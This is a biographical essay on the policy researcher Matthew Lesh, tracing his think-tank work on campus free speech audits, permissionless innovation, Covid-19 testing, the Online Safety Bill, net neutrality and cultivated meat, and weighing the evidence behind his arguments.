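# Matthew Lesh: a professional biography

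## Education and early career in Australia, to 2018

Matthew Lesh is a public policy researcher and commentator who has spent most of his career at free-market think tanks in Australia and Britain. He was working at the Institute of Public Affairs in Melbourne by early 2016 and was still a research fellow there in December 2018. He then moved to London as head of research at the Adam Smith Institute, where he stayed until the end of 2021. On 3 January 2022 he became head of public policy at another London think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs, according to the institute's announcement. By 2023 he was its director of public policy and communications, the title given in his speaker profile for the Battle of Ideas, a debating festival. In 2024 he joined Freshwater Strategy, an Australian polling, research and advisory firm, as its country manager in London.

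The three think tanks have much the same outlook. Lesh's *Review into university freedom of speech*, a submission to a government inquiry from around the end of 2018, lists causes the IPA supports, including the free flow of capital, limited government, the rule of law and representative democracy. The IPA was founded in 1943. The ASI, named after the eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith, and the IEA both argue for free markets in Britain. When Lesh joined the IEA, he praised its defence of classical economics in the decades after the Second World War, when British governments favoured a larger role for the state. In 2018 the IPA stated that its funding came from members, subscribers, and philanthropic and corporate donors, without naming them. It now states on the web page for Lesh's *Free Speech On Campus Audit 2016* (2016) that it is funded entirely by individual supporters.

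Lesh earned a Bachelor of Arts with first-class honours at the University of Melbourne. He majored in politics and international studies, and in history, according to *Matthew Lesh*, a profile from FEE, an American free-market foundation. He then completed a master's degree in public policy and administration at the London School of Economics, where he won the Peter Self Prize for the best overall result, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Matthew Lesh, Fellow* also notes. None of these biographies gives a year for either degree.

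In May 2013 Lesh wrote an article for *Farrago*, Melbourne's student magazine, which helps a little with the chronology, though he did not mention whether he was enrolled at the time. In *More Than Left And Right* (Lesh, 2013), he wrote as a young supporter of the Liberal Party, Australia's main centre-right party, and urged the party to accept same-sex marriage. He thought conservatives could support it because they value stable relationships, and liberals because they want the state to leave people alone. In the short term he wanted a conscience vote, which frees members of parliament from the party line, and in the longer term a change of party policy. He warned that his generation would look like hypocrites if the party went on combining "small government in economics, but big government in the social sphere".

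Before joining the IPA, he worked for state and federal parliamentarians and in digital communications, and he founded a start-up that developed mobile apps. FEE lists the parliamentary work and the digital communications separately, while ITIF's *Matthew Lesh*, a 2026 profile from an American technology policy institute, says he advised politicians on digital communications, so these may have been one job or two. None of the profiles names the politicians or the company, or dates the work.

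### The campus free speech audit

Lesh's largest project at the IPA was on speech at universities. He ran it from its start in early 2016, and that May the IPA published his first audit, which rated each of Australia's 42 universities red, amber or green. He adapted the method from two foreign models. The older came from the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American campaign group that rates US universities' speech rules. The other, a British ranking by the online magazine *Spiked*, counted incidents as well as written rules.

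A university's rating depended on its policies and on past actions by its administrators or students. Lesh set out the grading rules in the 2018 edition, which extended the 2016 method. A policy was rated red if it restricted speech plainly and broadly, as a ban on "offensive" remarks would. It was rated amber if its effect depended on how administrators applied it, such as a ban on offensive speech that included a test of reasonableness and covered only repeated conduct. An action was rated red if it kept a view from an audience, as when a university cancelled a speaker, and amber if the attempt failed. A university was rated red overall if it received a red rating for either policy or action.

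In 2016, 33 universities were rated red (79 per cent), eight amber (19 per cent) and one, the University of New England, green. Lesh's later comparison tables show that 28 universities had red policies that year, so the other five must have been rated red for incidents alone. FIRE's *Survey of Australian Universities Reveals Dire Outlook for Campus Free Speech* highlighted some of the rules he objected to: bans on sarcasm at the University of Queensland and Western Sydney University, and a $50 fine at Murdoch University for abusive or insulting language.

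An audit like this can show what universities have put in their rulebooks, which matters because any administrator can use a loosely worded rule. It cannot show how often anyone enforces the rules, or whether students keep quiet because of them. Lesh also took his evidence on incidents from published reports, mostly covering the previous five years, and acknowledged that many incidents go unreported. A campus that journalists watch closely will therefore have more incidents counted against it than one they ignore.

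In 2017 Lesh added a numerical ranking, the Hostility Score, which made this problem worse. Each red policy or action added three points and each amber one added one, while a standalone policy protecting intellectual freedom subtracted three. In 2018 the University of Sydney scored 58 and the next highest universities 17, although Sydney's policies were only amber and it had a freedom policy. Most of its total presumably came from a long list of reported incidents. The score could also contradict the colour rating. The University of Notre Dame Australia was rated red but scored 1, lower than the amber-rated University of Melbourne, which scored 4.

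Lesh reported that the total across all universities rose 82 per cent, from 201 in 2016 to 366 in 2018, and took this as a sign of growing censorship. But the total also rises when the auditor finds more documents and press reports, so the increase is weak evidence that campuses had become less free.

Better evidence of students' experiences came later, from the federal government's annual student survey, which has included questions on freedom of expression since 2021. *Uni students report 'serious' free speech problem*, by the news agency AAP, reported the Menzies Research Centre's analysis of the answers. The think tank, which is aligned with the Liberal Party, found that at every public university at least one student in five did not feel free to express their views. This supports Lesh's general worry but doesn't link that reluctance to the written policies on which he based most of his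 ratings.

The day after *The Australian* reported the first audit, Melbourne's vice-chancellor, Glyn Davis, wrote to the newspaper. In *Response to article on freedom of speech at universities*, Davis (2016) disputed a claim in the newspaper's report that the university had removed students from campus in 2013 over a poster quoting the former prime minister John Howard. He wrote that university security records did not mention the incident and that he knew of no complaint, though he acknowledged that this lack of evidence did not prove anything.

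In the 2017 edition, Lesh wrote that Charles Sturt University's anti-racism policy forbade sarcasm. The university's vice-chancellor, Andrew Vann, replied in The Daily Advertiser's *CSU vice chancellor slams factually inaccurate hostility claims* that the word was nowhere in that policy. It was in the guidelines on harassment and bullying, which listed sarcasm among behaviours that might amount to bullying. Lesh cited the correct document in 2018. Whether such a list "forbids" sarcasm is open to interpretation. Universities Australia, which represents the universities, complained in general terms of critics who quoted selectively from policies and codes.

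In December 2018, after leaving the vice-chancellorship, Davis made the fullest case against the audit in a speech that The Conversation published. He called the 2017 edition the most substantial survey in the debate but criticised its method for taking rules out of context. His example was the Murdoch fine. He said a student with a complaint about insulting behaviour would first find definitions, advice and people to contact. The by-law came at the end of that process, and even then the first sanction was removal from university land. Davis also counted five confrontations with speakers and one withdrawn invitation in the 2017 audit, over several years, which he thought a modest number for a crisis.

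The Murdoch example is a fair criticism of how Lesh scored policies, but it does not explain why a university needs a fine for insulting language at all. Davis himself conceded that some university rules were unnecessary and possibly harmful. According to Lesh, Davis also admitted changing Melbourne's policies in response to the audit.

The Conversation's *We need to talk about the actual threats to academic freedom* made a different objection, accusing the IPA of conflating academic freedom with freedom of expression. Academic freedom is the right of scholars to research, teach and comment without interference, while freedom of expression belongs to everyone. Lesh's audit examined only policies that applied to students, and a university with a clumsy student code of conduct might still protect its researchers well.

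### The French review

In November 2018 the education minister, Dan Tehan, announced a review of free speech at universities under Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia. Lesh wrote to French on the IPA's behalf and attached the new 2018 audit, which gave 35 universities a red rating. He also pointed out that the law already required universities, as a condition of federal funding, to have a policy upholding "free intellectual inquiry". By his count, only nine of the 42 had a standalone policy.

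Lesh wanted universities to abolish the rules he had criticised, adopt policies protecting intellectual freedom, and sign the University of Chicago's statement on free expression, which holds that a university should not shield people from ideas they find offensive. If they refused, he wanted Parliament to pass laws like those in several American states. These typically stop universities from cancelling invited speakers, require penalties for students who repeatedly disrupt others' speech, and require universities to stay neutral on public controversies.

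This was an unusual request from a think tank that favours limited government, as Davis remarked. Lesh answered that universities are public institutions that received $13.86 billion a year in public money, so they could not expect complete autonomy. But he saw a danger in going as far as Jeremy Sammut of the Centre for Independent Studies, another Australian think tank, who had proposed fining universities that failed to uphold free speech. Lesh thought fines would leave politicians and officials to decide what counted as a restriction, and he preferred requiring universities to report publicly each year.

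French disagreed with Lesh about the scale of the problem but agreed with part of his diagnosis. In the Australian Department of Education's *Report of the Independent Review of Freedom of Speech* (March 2019), he wrote that claims of a free speech crisis were "not substantiated" and called the audit's colour-coded scoring a "polemical device". He also found that many universities had broad, loosely worded rules that administrators could use to erode free speech, and he was not persuaded by the leading research universities' assurances that their existing policies were comprehensive. He mainly recommended a voluntary model code for universities and clearer definitions in the law.

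That was well short of the American-style legislation Lesh had suggested. Parliament later acted on the definitions, passing an amendment that requires higher education providers to have a policy upholding both freedom of speech and academic freedom, according to Business News' *Academic freedom a work in progress*.

### *Democracy in a Divided Australia*

Lesh's book came out in September 2018 from Connor Court, an Australian publisher. It is about a division that he thought had replaced the old one between classes. The publisher's description, in the bookseller Readings' listing *Democracy in a Divided Australia* (2018), defines "Inners" as highly educated, progressive city-dwellers who value change, diversity and self-fulfilment, and "Outers" as instinctive traditionalists who value stability, safety and unity. According to the description, Inners are a minority but run both main parties,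 the public service, the universities, large companies and the media, while Outers see little of themselves in public debate and lose faith in the major parties.

According to an account of the book in Crikey, an Australian news site, Inners and Outers can each be left or right, and Lesh also sorted people into smaller groups such as the "aspirational", the "old elite", the "new elite" and the "left behind". An Outer can become an Inner through education and a successful career. Lesh's proposed remedy for the division was "liberal populism", a programme based on egalitarianism, localism, freedom, dignity and unity.

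The publisher presented the book as the first empirically grounded study of Australia's political tribes. Crikey's reviewer, who had low expectations of right-of-centre think tanks, credited Lesh with providing plenty of data and quantitative analysis, with 73 pages of notes and bibliography supporting 210 pages of readable text. The review does not name the data sets. At the launch in a Melbourne bar, the reviewer asked whether ethnicity or migration status helped to define an Outer, and Lesh said he had not collected that data. This is a serious omission in a theory about who feels shut out of Australian public life, because many migrants live in the outer suburbs that the book associates with Outers, and Lesh could not test whether they fit the type.

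The same reviewer found the book surprisingly pluralist, and quoted a passage in which Lesh wrote that every subculture should be able to keep its distinct qualities. Senator James Paterson, a former IPA staff member who launched the book, joked that Lesh was more of an Inner than an Outer.

The Spectator Australia's *Are you an Innie or an Outie?* (2018) was more sympathetic. Its reviewer admitted that the two categories were easy to dismiss as simplistic but found Lesh "thoughtful and subtle", and took his main insight to be that Inners dominate politics whichever party governs. Much of the review applied the categories to the Liberal Party's internal quarrels, casting the deposed prime minister Malcolm Turnbull as the arch-Inner and his successor Scott Morrison as a born Outer. The reviewer's one doubt was about the proposed remedy, liberal populism, which would require Inners to share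 power with everyone else. The reviewer could not see why they would ever agree to that.

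## Head of research at the Adam Smith Institute, 2018 to 2021

Lesh's move to London became public around Christmas 2018, when the political news site Guido Fawkes reported a "Christmas shakeup" at the ASI. He succeeded Sam Dumitriu, who had left in October to become research director of The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank for founders of new businesses. Lesh's starting date is unclear, but by 1 January 2019 the ASI's blog had published his article on the promise of new technology, subtitled "Why Everything Will Be Awesome".

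As head of research, he ran the institute's research programme and publications, wrote papers himself and commented on policy in the press and on air. His earliest listed columns for City AM, the London business newspaper, were on banks in May 2019 and e-scooters in February 2020.

In the summer of 2020 the institute started a podcast, *The Pin Factory*, with Lesh as a host. The name refers to Adam Smith's use of pin-making to illustrate the division of labour. In an early episode, recorded on 26 June, Lesh and the deputy director, Matt Kilcoyne, talked to Kate Andrews of The Spectator about lifting the lockdown, trade talks and the American election. Lesh was still on the programme for its review of the year on 21 December 2021. By the episode of 7 January 2022, listed on the institute's podcast page, Daniel Pryor was head of research and Lesh had joined the IEA.

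### *Safeguarding Progress* and permissionless innovation

In June 2019 Lesh set out his general view of technology policy in *Safeguarding Progress*, a paper he wrote with Dumitriu and Philip Salter, the founder of The Entrepreneurs Network. They urged the British government to adopt "permissionless innovation", a term they took from the American policy researcher Adam Thierer. Under this principle, entrepreneurs may try new products and business models without asking permission, and government steps in only when there is clear, demonstrable harm to the public.

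They contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict an activity because of risks that nobody has yet established. A regulator following that principle asks innovators to show that a product is harmless, which is difficult before anyone has used it. Lesh and his co-authors wanted the regulator to have to show harm instead. They doubted that officials could predict which inventions would be useful, and suspected established companies of exaggerating risks to keep rivals out. They still expected new firms to obey ordinary law, as Google, Facebook and Amazon had done in their early years.

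Much of the paper defended the rule that online platforms are not liable for what users post unless they fail to remove illegal material after a complaint. Lesh and colleagues compared a platform to a library, which, unlike a publisher, is not liable for a libel in one of its books. They wanted to extend similar protection to the developers of drones, robots and AI, reasoning that nobody sues a printer manufacturer over the words its customers print. The analogy fits a 3D printer, which makes what its user designs, better than it fits an AI system that composes the text itself.

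The economic argument was about fixed costs. The cost of human moderation rises roughly with a platform's size, whereas automated moderation is expensive to develop but cheap to extend to more posts. A large company can spread the development cost over billions of posts and a great deal of revenue, while a start-up has to find much the same money with few users. The same is true of legal advice and paperwork. A law that makes such systems necessary makes entering the market more expensive, and the companies that grew before the law keep their lead.

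The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was another example. It required companies to obtain consent for many uses of personal data. Google and Facebook could ask their own users directly, but a small advertising firm had to rely on newspapers and other websites to ask for it. Lesh and his colleagues cited reports that advertisers had shifted spending towards the two companies as a result.

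The evidence for all this was uneven. In one survey they quoted, 72 per cent of technology investors agreed that liability would burden start-ups more than global giants. But the survey came from Allied for Startups, which lobbies for start-ups, and it recorded opinions rather than costs. Their estimate of $7.8 billion for complying with the GDPR covered 500 of the world's largest companies, so it could not show that small firms had fared worse. A more relevant study, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found that investment in young European technology firms had dropped after the GDPR took effect, although it measured only the short run. Lesh and his co-authors also conceded that Britain might lose more than it gained by loosening its data rules after Brexit, if doing so stopped British firms from moving data freely to and from the EU.

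A harder problem is what counts as clear harm. On social media and teenagers, they relied on research by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who had analysed 355,358 records and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That is good evidence against a general crisis, but it is little help in assessing serious harm to a small number of vulnerable children, who were the ones many supporters of regulation had in mind.

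### *Testing Times*

Lesh made a similar case against official gatekeeping in *Testing Times*, which the ASI published on 2 April 2020. In it he tried to explain why Britain was testing so few people for Covid-19. Relative to population, South Korea had tested four times as many people as Britain, Germany almost three times as many and the United States almost twice as many. Britain was in the bottom quarter of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for testing.

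He blamed the early decision to send every test to a single laboratory run by Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency. PHE had since brought in its other laboratories and a limited number in the National Health Service (NHS), but much of the country's capacity remained idle. In *Testing times in this coronavirus crisis*, its press release for the paper, the Adam Smith Institute counted more than 600 accredited medical laboratories. Of these, 474 belonged to the NHS, 120 were private and 12 belonged to the public health agencies of England and Wales. Dozens of university laboratories were also suitable.

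The figures show fairly clearly that Britain had fallen behind in testing. The science writer Matt Ridley, who wrote about the paper in The Spectator, noted that the country had ranked fifth for viral testing as recently as 14 March. The figures are less convincing as evidence of the cause. Lesh emphasised that the United States had increased its daily testing 21-fold since 16 March while British capacity had only just over doubled, but the Americans had started from a very low base. South Korea had prepared for an epidemic after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015. The day before the paper appeared, the minister Michael Gove had blamed a global shortage of the chemicals used in testing, according to City AM's *UK urged to include private sector to ramp up coronavirus testing*. Other countries faced that shortage too, so it cannot be the whole explanation, but extra laboratories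 would have needed the same chemicals.

Lesh wanted the government to approve private laboratories quickly and make far more use of NHS and university laboratories. He also wanted it to accept tests that foreign regulators had approved and to stop requiring PHE to recheck positive results. He proposed a public appeal to companies to make testing kits, like the one ministers had already made for ventilators. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary who chaired the House of Commons health committee at the time, supported the call to use every available laboratory.

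On the day the paper came out, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, opened testing to the private sector and set a target of 100,000 tests a day. In the Adam Smith Institute's *ASI welcomes Hancock COVID-19 testing plan*, Lesh said the change "couldn't come soon enough". The institute did not claim to have caused the change, and the government had presumably prepared its plan before seeing the paper.

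In *Getting back on track*, an analysis published in the medical journal The BMJ in June 2020, the public health specialists Roderick, Macfarlane and Pollock reached almost the opposite diagnosis to Lesh's, though they did not discuss his paper. They argued that England already had a system for controlling infectious disease, in which family doctors, local authorities and public laboratories worked together, but that governments had weakened it over several decades. Instead of rebuilding it, they argued, ministers had created a parallel system around private contractors. One contractor, Randox, had a testing contract worth £133 million, compared with the £86.9 million that PHE had received for infectious disease, surveillance and outbreak management in 2018-19. Randox reportedly sent 67,000 tests to the United States because it lacked capacity, and 29,500 of the results were invalid. Roderick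 and colleagues wanted local authorities and the NHS and PHE laboratories to have enough money to lead testing and contact tracing.

Lesh had also asked for greater use of NHS laboratories, and he objected to centralisation as strongly as they did. The government built a commercial and centralised system, with large new "Lighthouse" laboratories that, according to the president of the Institute of Biomedical Science, froze out the NHS ones. That system's failures count against the government's choice more than against the mixture of public and private laboratories that Lesh had proposed.

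Lesh is more open to criticism on speed. The University of Sussex's *New study reveals flaws in UK Coronavirus testing system* compared Britain with countries including Germany and South Korea, both of which he had held up as models. Most of the countries used accredited laboratories with experience of infectious disease, whereas Britain's Lighthouse laboratories bypassed accreditation. Lesh had started from a count of accredited laboratories, but he had also asked for faster approvals and less red tape, and the Sussex findings show the risk in asking for those. The BMJ proposal also had a practical difficulty. According to *The Struggles That Led to the Unwise Demise of the Public Health Laboratory Service* (2025), England had no established laboratory network when the pandemic arrived and had to build one with universities and private companies. More money for the local system might have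 served the country better over several years, but it could hardly have delivered mass testing in a few weeks.

### The campaign against the Online Safety Bill

Lesh's longest campaign at the ASI began in April 2019, when the government published the Online Harms White Paper, and continued after he left. The white paper proposed regulating what people post and see online, mainly by giving internet companies a "duty of care" to their users that covered both illegal and harmful activity. It would be similar to the duty of care in ordinary law, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps to protect others from foreseeable harm, like the one employers owe their staff. A regulator would enforce the new duty, possibly with fines, prison for senior executives or the blocking of websites.

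The proposals applied to almost any site where users interact, including search engines and discussion forums, and covered "trolling", "disinformation" and other speech that might be legal. The BBC, the Washington Post and Forbes carried Lesh's criticisms, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *ASI warning on online harms white paper heeded*. In *Safeguarding Progress* two months later, he and his co-authors objected that "one man's trolling is another man's important argument", and asked whether people could still mock politicians with memes.

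In May 2021 the government published a draft Online Safety Bill, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, would enforce. The fiercest argument was about "legal but harmful" speech, meaning content that breaks no law but might harm the person who sees it. Content counted as harmful to adults if it posed a material risk of "significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities". Lesh called the draft "an incoherent train wreck" in *Online Safety Bill*, a statement the Adam Smith Institute issued in response.

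He gave Parliament his detailed objections that September, in *Written evidence submitted by The Adam Smith Institute (OSB0129)*. He argued that people differ so widely in what upsets them that no company could work out what an adult of ordinary sensibilities would feel. Companies facing large fines for leaving harmful material up would use automated filters and remove anything doubtful. A right of appeal would not help much, because the debate would have moved on by the time a platform restored a post. Ofcom would write the codes of practice and a minister could alter them, probably without a proper debate in Parliament.

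Lesh also thought the Bill's protections for free speech were weak. It gave companies firm safety duties but only required them to "have regard to" freedom of expression. He thought the special protections for journalism and "democratic" content made matters worse, because they gave reporters and politicians more freedom than everyone else. On privacy, he expected that adults would have to show passports or driving licences to use ordinary websites, and he compared scanning private messages to the Post Office opening everyone's letters.

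His point about incentives is the most persuasive, because it holds even if ministers and regulators act in good faith. Germany's experience offers some support. Under a law there, platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and soon after it took effect in 2018, Twitter suspended a satirical magazine that had parodied a far-right politician. But the draft Bill required the largest platforms to state in their terms of service how they would treat legal content that might harm adults, and to apply those terms consistently. It did not order platforms to delete such content, so Lesh's claim that the requirement amounted to a ban was a prediction about how nervous companies would behave.

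He recommended taking legal speech and private messages out of the Bill, making free speech Ofcom's first priority, and giving the police more resources to pursue people who commit crimes online. He also wanted the law to cover only the biggest platforms. This fitted his concern for small firms, but it would have exempted many sites like Gab, a small social network known for hosting extremists. In 2019 he and his co-authors had themselves warned that strict rules on mainstream platforms could push harmful material onto such sites.

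Lesh continued the campaign after moving to the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in January 2022. While the Bill was still in draft, he and Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey, proposed a fallback in case ministers refused to abandon it. The IEA's *Online Safety Bill needs independent scrutiny to protect free speech* explains that they wanted an independent reviewer of online safety law, modelled partly on the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, considered this a reasonable way to limit the damage but preferred a complete rethink.

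The Bill entered Parliament in March. On 27 June 2022 the Institute of Economic Affairs published *An Unsafe Bill*, by Lesh and Victoria Hewson, the IEA's head of regulatory affairs. By then the Bill was 110 pages longer than its first draft. Lesh and Hewson repeated the case against restricting legal speech but gave equal attention to illegal content, which had attracted less notice. A platform would have to act on material that it "reasonably" considered illegal, whereas a criminal court convicts only when it is sure beyond reasonable doubt, after hearing about context and intent. The platform would have little time to investigate and could be fined 10 per cent of its global revenue for a wrong decision. Lesh and Hewson expected companies to remove a lot of speech that no court would have punished.

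They also attacked the government's cost estimate of £2.5 billion over ten years. Spread evenly across the more than 25,000 companies affected, this comes to less than £10,000 a year each. That would hurt a volunteer-run forum, but it is hard to reconcile with Lesh's earlier warning of "crippling" costs for start-ups. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Online Safety Bill hands unprecedented censorship powers to Secretary of State*, however, pointed out that officials had priced legal advice at only £39.23 an hour and had not tried to estimate the effect on innovation or competition. It also cited a study of the GDPR that found an 8 per cent fall in smaller firms' profits and no effect on large technology companies. This was better evidence for Lesh's argument about small firms than the investor survey he had quoted in 2019.

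Opposition to the Bill went well beyond free-market think tanks. The Conservative MP David Davis praised *An Unsafe Bill*, and Ruth Smeeth, a former Labour MP who ran the campaign group Index on Censorship, responded to its publication by repeating her own criticisms. Smeeth and Davis had helped launch a campaign against the draft Bill in 2021.

Even critics of the Bill accepted part of the case for it. In Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post *The Online Safety Bill*, a security researcher who had just spoken on an ASI panel wrote that platforms seemed to listen only to copyright owners and the police. Ordinary people, including the young, struggled to get illegal material taken down, and the proposal to make companies respond to them had wide support. A barrister or police officer can do little for a teenager who needs a post removed that afternoon. Prospect's *Why the online safety bill threatens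 free speech* also accepted a case for restrictions to protect children and vulnerable adults.

Much of the force of this case came from Molly Russell, who took her own life in 2017 at the age of 14. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that self-harm and suicide material she had seen online had contributed to her death. Much of the material that worries parents in such cases is legal, and the platform's software may keep recommending it. Lesh preferred to prosecute individual offenders, which does nothing about that. He and Hewson had a point in saying that the government lacked evidence for many of the Bill's measures, but their objection was much weaker where children were concerned.

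In November 2022 the government dropped the duties on legal content harmful to adults. It also abandoned a proposed offence of intentionally causing psychological distress, which Lesh and Hewson had opposed. Nobody can credit these changes to his papers specifically, because many MPs and campaigners had also asked for changes. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful material, in some cases by checking users' ages. The largest platforms must also enforce their terms of service and give adults tools to filter out certain kinds of legal content.

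In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Return of the Online Safety Bill*, a few days before the government announced the changes, Lesh welcomed the expected removal of the "legal but harmful" duties but thought the Bill's other problems were at least as important. He named automated monitoring, the low threshold for treating content as illegal, age checks and the threat to encryption. All of these remained in the Act in some form. Platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is. Ofcom can order a service to search private messages for child sexual abuse material, although ministers told Parliament that it would do so only where this was technically feasible. The Act did not create an independent reviewer.

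## Public policy posts at the Institute of Economic Affairs, 2022 to 2024

Lesh confirmed his move to the IEA in mid-October 2021, while still at the ASI, and started as head of public policy on 3 January 2022. The IEA listed his interests as emerging technologies, online speech and the regulatory state. The climate news site DeSmog reported in *Tory Climate Policies are 'Socialist' Says New Head of Policy* (2021) that he had called the government's climate policies "socialist" and had likened proposed green legislation to a "Soviet Five Year Plan".

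He became director of public policy and communications in early 2023, most probably in mid-March. The Institute of Economic Affairs' announcement, *IEA appoints Matthew Lesh as new Director of Public Policy and Communications*, is undated, but other documents narrow it down. A press comment of 27 January still used his old title, head of public policy. Annabel Denham was still director of communications on 12 February, according to the institute's *Reflections on Rishi's Reshuffle* (2023). The institute used Lesh's old title again in its newsletter of 12 March, *Time to rebuild Britain* (2023), and his new one in its response to the Budget three days later. A new title can take time to appear in newsletters, so he may have had the job slightly earlier.

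In the new post, he ran the institute's dealings with the press and public as well as its policy work. The communications team had four members, including Lesh, and he introduced a redesigned newsletter to readers. James Forder, not Lesh, directed the IEA's academic research.

On 1 August 2023 the IEA announced that Mark Littlewood, its director general for almost 14 years, would step down. Two days later, Guido Fawkes' *Institute of Economic Affairs Director General Runners and Riders* included Lesh among 13 possible successors. The site called him "a good media performer" and asked whether he could manage "two promotions within six months". The list was gossip and does not show that he applied. The site admitted that it was mostly arbitrary, and it also included the former prime minister Liz Truss. In October the institute appointed Tom Clougherty of the Centre for Policy Studies, another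 free-market think tank, as executive director.

### *Expanding the Web*

In June 2022 Lesh co-wrote *An Unsafe Bill*, about what people post online. That December the Institute of Economic Affairs published his *Expanding the Web*, in which he argues against net neutrality, the principle that internet service providers should treat all traffic equally. Net neutrality rules generally bar a provider such as BT from blocking, slowing down or speeding up particular websites or services, with exceptions for technical, security and legal reasons.

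Britain's rules came from a European Union regulation that took effect in 2016, and Britain kept them after Brexit. Lesh argued that the country had not needed them. Before 2016 it had relied on competition between providers, openness about how they managed traffic, and self-regulation, an arrangement that the government and Ofcom had considered effective. In a later article, quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Regulator seizes new Brexit opportunity*, he cited a 2015 study by the consultancy WIK that found competition seemed to be stopping providers from blocking or slowing legal content.

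Lesh thought net neutrality rules made it harder for internet providers to manage congested networks, where a delay matters more to a video call than to a software download. He also thought the rules discouraged packages designed for particular customers or new technologies, and prevented providers from charging companies like Netflix for priority and spending the money on the network. He cited evidence that net neutrality reduced investment in infrastructure.

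His alternative was "net diversity", which applied permissionless innovation to broadband. Each provider would decide how to run its network, and customers would choose between them. If a provider abused its position, Ofcom or the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, could act afterwards under competition law.

Supporters of net neutrality worry about internet providers acting as gatekeepers. *Principles to Preserve & Protect an Open Internet*, a document from an internet industry body, quotes an American regulator praising an internet on which nobody decides which parts a consumer can reach. Lesh wanted that too, but expected competition to secure it. However, a website can reach a household only through that household's provider. A customer who dislikes the provider's choices may be able to switch, but a small website that cannot afford priority has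 no other way to reach that provider's customers.

This is especially awkward for Lesh because he had earlier warned that the costs of regulation favour large technology companies. A fee for faster delivery would favour them too, because Netflix could pay it more easily than a new competitor. Google, Amazon and Netflix nevertheless opposed the change because they did not want to pay for access to users. BT, Three and Virgin Media O2 supported it because they hoped to receive the money. Lesh has a stronger case for letting providers sell different packages to their own customers than for letting them charge websites.

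### *Bangers and Cash*

Lesh's next paper, *Bangers & Cash* (January 2023), was about cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. He accepted much of the environmental and ethical criticism of livestock farming, including its greenhouse gas emissions, land and water use, and treatment of animals on industrial farms. But he doubted that a meat tax or campaigns for veganism would change many people's diets. He hoped instead for an affordable alternative that tasted as good.

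Developers presented the first cultivated burger in London in 2013, and according to Lesh, production costs had since fallen by 99 per cent. Singapore approved a cultivated chicken nugget for sale in 2020. In Britain, a company needed approval under "novel food" rules inherited from the EU, a process that took 35 months on average, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Red tape could strangle Britain's lab meat revolution, warns new report*.

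Lesh made four proposals:

- The Food Standards Agency, which assesses new foods, should set up an advice unit and clarify what evidence it wants from companies.
- The government should revise the existing rules to give innovation priority.
- A "food sandbox" should let companies try products under the regulator's supervision.
- Britain should recognise approvals from other countries.

These are fairly cautious proposals for an advocate of permissionless innovation. Lesh wanted approval to be faster and more predictable, but he did not suggest letting companies sell cultivated meat without it. Some advance checking makes sense for food, because customers cannot judge the safety of a new production process by looking at the product. Recognising foreign approvals would avoid duplicated work, but it would make British safety depend on the quality of foreign regulators' assessments.

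In its press release, the institute said cultivated meat could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 78 to 96 per cent and land use by 99 per cent, and predicted that it would add up to £2.1 billion to the British economy by 2030. These benefits were less certain than the delays, because they were projections and nobody was yet making cultivated meat on anything like the scale of ordinary farming. The estimated energy saving ranged from 7 to 45 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

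Lesh continued to promote the paper after publishing it. He visited Ivy Farm Technologies in Oxford with a journalist from The Telegraph, and the company's chief executive said it might have to move to the United States. When British regulators approved a cultivated pet food, Lesh asked why they could not start approving cultivated meat for people to eat, since Singapore already had.

In May 2024, Florida became the first American state to ban cultivated meat. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Florida cultivated meat ban undermines liberty*, Lesh blamed a governor looking for a "culture war" and a meat industry that wanted to keep out a competitor. His objection is persuasive against an outright ban, which takes the choice away from consumers however safe the product turns out to be, but it doesn't address the position of people who would accept cultivated meat after a slow and thorough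 assessment.

### Columns, broadcasting and the podcast

Lesh's papers were mostly about technology, but in the media he commented on almost any economic question. In March 2022 he called on the IEA's blog for Britain to open its borders to Ukrainian refugees. A year later, he told the Evening Standard that freezing income tax thresholds during high inflation was "a gigantic tax rise by stealth", because rising wages would push more people into higher tax bands.

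In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *'Nowhere near radical enough', IEA Director General responds to the Budget*, Lesh welcomed two measures in the March 2023 Budget. One let companies immediately deduct the full cost of machinery from their taxable profits, and the other was a plan to recognise medicines approved by trustworthy foreign regulators. But he objected to the rise in corporation tax from 19 to 25 per cent.

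He wrote a fortnightly column for City AM and appeared regularly in The Spectator and other publications. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Is George Osborne 'deluded'?* (2023), a newsletter of 7 May, gives an example of his weekly output. That week he argued in The Spectator against the former chancellor George Osborne's proposal to phase out smoking, discussed Labour's housing plans for the website CapX, and used his City AM column to answer claims that supermarket profiteering had pushed up food prices.

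Lesh also hosted the IEA's weekly podcast. In February 2023 he discussed China's role in building the world's 5G mobile networks with a telecoms specialist. He also interviewed the consultant Roslyn Layton for an episode on net neutrality. The IEA's *What Is Net Neutrality?* introduced their conversation by asking why net neutrality was "damaging", which assumed that it was harmful.

On 25 October 2023, Lesh published a blog post about a bill to give the CMA more power over large digital companies, warning that unaccountable regulators might "strangle innovation and investment". The next day he responded to the prime minister's speech on AI, and on 28 October he was due to join a panel at the Battle of Ideas on whether the state helps or hinders economic revival.

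### AI in 2023

Lesh does not appear to have written a longer paper on AI at the IEA. The Battle of Ideas profile from October 2023 lists his papers on cultivated meat, net neutrality and online safety, and none of his dated posts on the institute's blog between 2022 and 2024 is about AI. His 2023 views on AI appear mainly in a newspaper column and a short press statement.

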